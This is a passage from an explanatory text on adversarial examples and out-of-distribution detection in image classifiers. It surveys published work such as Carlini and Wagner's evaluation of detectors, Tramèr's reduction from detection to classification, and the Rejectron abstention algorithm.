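The cat score leads by 0.2t − 2. With only these two labels, the logistic formula gives "cat" a probability of 50% at t = 10, 88% at t = 20 and 99.97% at t = 50, approaching 100% as t grows. This doesn't happen in directions where the top two scores rise at exactly the same rate, but such directions are very rare. Dividing every score by a constant, as defensive distillation's temperature does, slows the rise in probability but doesn't stop it.

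The theorem matters because nothing in such a network makes its confidence depend on how familiar an input is. It doesn't show that a network will be certain about any particular picture, because pixel values have a maximum and so a photograph can't go infinitely far in any direction. Hein and his co-authors suggested training networks to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to raise the confidence. This helps near those images, but the theorem still applies further out.

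### How a detector decides to abstain

Most open-set and anomaly detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the network's highest probability. Engineers might set the threshold so that 95% of familiar held-out photos pass. Other methods try to find a better score:

- ODIN divides the raw scores by a large temperature and adjusts the input slightly before looking at the highest probability. Familiar inputs tend to respond more strongly to the adjustment.
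- A method by Kimin Lee and colleagues trains the network to give every label the same probability on synthetic images near the edge of the training data.
- OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult designed for open-set recognition, measures how far an input's internal scores are from the average for its class, and moves some of the probability to an extra "unknown" label if they are far away.

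When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a decent detector can reject mostly familiar ones. Suppose it catches 85% of unfamiliar photos and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones, and that one photo in a hundred is unfamiliar. Of 10,000 photos, it will reject 85 unfamiliar and 495 familiar ones, so about six in seven rejections are mistakes.

New classes are harder to detect when they resemble the old ones. Many early tests used anomalies such as random noise or textures, which are easy to tell from photos of objects. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues therefore made ImageNet-O, with 2,000 photos of things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They kept only photos that ResNet-50 labelled confidently, so the highest-probability score was bound to fail for that network. The score was also close to useless for other networks, which were often more confident on these photos than on photos of the familiar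 classes.

The highest probability is still the baseline that new methods have to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) examines how much a new method, CANARY, improves on it and what the improvement depends on. The task is slightly different, since CANARY has to predict which of a classifier's answers are wrong, including those on familiar classes. The tests use damaged photos, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A, with ObjectNet held back to check whether the improvement carries over to another collection.

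The paper's main measure doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photos wrong. If it answers only the 800 it is most sure of and 20 of those are wrong, its error rate at 80% coverage is 2.5%. The measure plots this error rate at every level of coverage and takes the area between that curve and the one for a perfect ranking, which would put all 100 mistakes last. It shows how well the classifier ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, regardless of how many it gets right. None of these tests includes an attacker trying to make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

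### Detecting attacks by their statistics

A classifier that can't label attacked inputs correctly might still be able to recognise them and abstain. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) gave a general argument that such detection should be possible. They reasoned that a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if they came from the distribution it had learned. Because it mislabels them, they must come from a different distribution, and a statistical test can tell two distributions apart given enough samples.

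Their test compares a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of training examples. It measures how much the batches differ, then checks how often two batches from the same source would differ that much by chance. For MNIST digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, the test detected the attack every time with 50 images. It needed 100 images to detect an attack that changes only a few pixels. Even with 500, it did not detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel.

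The test can detect an attack but can't identify which inputs are part of it, so Grosse and colleagues also added an "outlier" label to the classifier and trained it to assign that label to adversarial examples. On MNIST, the classifier flagged over 99% of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method and 84% of those with a few changed pixels. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

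The general argument is incomplete because a classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. A mistake therefore doesn't prove that an input came from a different distribution than the training data. Even if the distributions differ, the size of the difference depends on which attack the attacker chooses.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of these. Their optimisation attack makes smaller changes than the attacks Grosse and colleagues had used, and it evaded the statistical test without any adjustment. The test did not detect a batch of 100 altered digits, and it failed on CIFAR-10 photos even with all 10,000 test images.

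The outlier label did better at first, flagging 98.5% of attacked digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier with the extra label included. They used the usual method of targeting a particular wrong digit, since an image given that label can't also be labelled "outlier". The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 in Euclidean distance.

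When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with one extra label, whose score is highest whenever the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack on the merged function then fools both. One way of merging them worked poorly against a detector based on random variation in the network's answers, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They traced this to misleading gradients and chose a different goal for the attack. If they had stopped at the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly strong.

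Several detectors relied on quirks of particular datasets. One detected attacks on MNIST because they changed pixels at the edge of the picture, which are almost always black in real digits. That signal is missing in CIFAR-10, where photos fill the frame. Another detector rejected inputs whose internal representation was unlike those of training examples with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples were more typical by this measure than the photos they were made from.

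Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detection sounds easier than correct labelling because a detector can reject anything suspicious. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it seems. Suppose that for a certain photo of a horse, a detector answers "horse", and that for every version within 8 brightness levels per pixel it either answers "horse" or abstains. It can then be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of 4 levels without abstaining:

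1. Show the altered photo to the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all photos within 4 levels of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search must succeed, because the original photo is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. Any photo it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, where the only label the detector can give is "horse". In the theory of error-correcting codes, the same reasoning shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

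This gives engineers a way to judge a new detector before anyone attacks it. A detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 photos at 8 levels implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 levels. When Tramèr was writing, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and none of their designers had mentioned such a breakthrough. An implausible result isn't necessarily false, but later attacks broke many of these detectors.

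The search in the second step would take hopelessly long for a deep network, so in principle a fast detector could exist where no fast classifier does. Tramèr replies that nobody knew how to use slow computation to make a classifier robust, and that the obstacle seemed to be a shortage of training data. The classifier built from the detector needs no more training examples than the detector does. This argument gives reason to doubt a claimed fast detector, but doesn't prove that one is impossible.

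### Starting from an unrelated image

Tramèr's argument concerns small changes to ordinary photos, but an attacker who can submit anything doesn't have to start with one. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, took images from outside a classifier's classes and altered them until the classifier gave a chosen label. For example, an attacker could alter a picture of a building, or plain noise, until a CIFAR-10 classifier labels it "cat" with high confidence.

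The classifier's average confidence was 0.53 on unaltered, unfamiliar images and 0.99 on familiar ones, so a confidence threshold separates the two reasonably well. ODIN and Lee's method caught close to 85% of the unfamiliar images. Altering those images raised the classifier's confidence to about 1.00. An attacker who can raise confidence this way can defeat a detector that uses it to measure familiarity, and in the worst case the detectors missed 99.8% of the altered images.

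Adversarial training also gave less protection against attacks that started from unrelated images. These attacks produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as attacks that started from the test set. Including a few altered unrelated images in the training helped, even against attacks that started from image collections not used in training.

Whether this matters depends on what the attacker gains. Nobody is harmed if a website labels noise as a cat. But Sehwag and colleagues also fooled a commercial content-moderation service and a traffic-sign classifier, where giving an unrelated image a particular label could be a problem.

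### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a classifier can have a guarantee even if an attacker who knows everything about it chooses the test inputs freely. Their proof requires that the classifier can abstain and can look at the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to abstain on.

A simple case shows why both are necessary. Suppose a machine gives readings between 0 and 100. Readings inside some unknown interval mean a fault, and all others are fine. All 10,000 training readings are fine, so the classifier labels every reading "fine". Any fault interval must lie between two neighbouring training readings, below the lowest one or above the highest.

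The attacker knows where the fault is, say around 41.37, and submits 10,000 readings there. A classifier that must always answer gets every one wrong. Abstention alone doesn't solve this. If the engineers have to choose in advance where the classifier abstains, they would have to include every gap, because the fault could be in any of them, and the classifier would reject nearly every new reading.

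Once the engineers can see the test inputs, the crowd of readings at 41.37 reveals the attack. They can reject every gap that contains more than 100 test readings and answer "fine" elsewhere. The faulty interval is in a single gap, so they make no errors if they reject that gap and at most 100 errors, or 1% of the batch, if they don't.

Rejecting these gaps also rejects some ordinary readings. With 10,000 test readings, fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 readings each. An average gap contains about 0.01% of ordinary readings, so rejecting 100 average gaps would reject about 1% of ordinary readings. An attacker who concentrated readings in the widest gaps could raise this to between 5% and 6%. Lowering the limit from 100 to 50 would halve the possible errors but allow about twice as many rejected gaps.

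For more complicated rules, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Look for another rule of the same kind that agrees with it on every training example but disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, and search again among the remaining inputs.
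4. Stop when no such rule is left.

The correct rule is one of the candidates in the search. When the search ends, even the correct rule disagrees with the classifier on at most a share ε of the test inputs among those it still answers, so the classifier makes no more errors than that. It also never abstains on a training example, and ordinary inputs come from the same source as those, so it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. With n labelled examples and n test inputs, both guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ for

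ε = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, and for linear filters with five words and a constant it is 6. At 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Family of rules | d | Labelled examples, and as many test inputs | ε |
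| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 2 | 10,000 | 7.6% |
| Intervals | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Five-word linear filters | 6 | 10,000 | 13.1% |
| Five-word linear filters | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1.6% |
| A very flexible family | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Over 100%, so no guarantee |

Suppose a provider trains a five-word filter on a million labelled messages and then receives a million new ones, of which spammers have rewritten 300,000 however they liked. The filter will mislabel at most about 16,000 of the million and reject at most about 16,000 of the 700,000 that nobody rewrote. It may reject any number of the rewritten messages, including all 300,000, which would be the right response if they are all unlike anything in training.

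This guarantee requires much more data than the standard one. When test inputs come from the training distribution, the error of a rule that fits the training examples shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it shrinks roughly with the square root of d/n, so cutting ε to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many examples, both labelled and unlabelled. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general. For deep networks, whose VC dimension can be in the millions or more, the formula gives no meaningful guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

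The proof also assumes that some rule in the family is always right. The five-word filter violates this, because a raffle notice and a spam message can contain the same listed words. If the best rule errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%. Each search in step 2 amounts to finding the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial data set, which is NP-hard for linear rules.

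In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a cruder version, which trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained where the difference was obvious. The main classifiers were trained on eight lower-case handwritten letters. To imitate a spammer, the researchers found one misread example of each letter and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet, a leading abstention method that does not look at the test inputs, had an error rate of about 77%. On another test set, where capital letters replaced the copies, it spotted the unfamiliar shapes and its error rate was under 1%. With a suitable threshold, the cruder version made few errors on both test sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

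Waiting for a batch is practical only for some uses. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could run such a check every day and take down offensive images it had missed. A car has to react to a strange road sign before it has seen thousands more.
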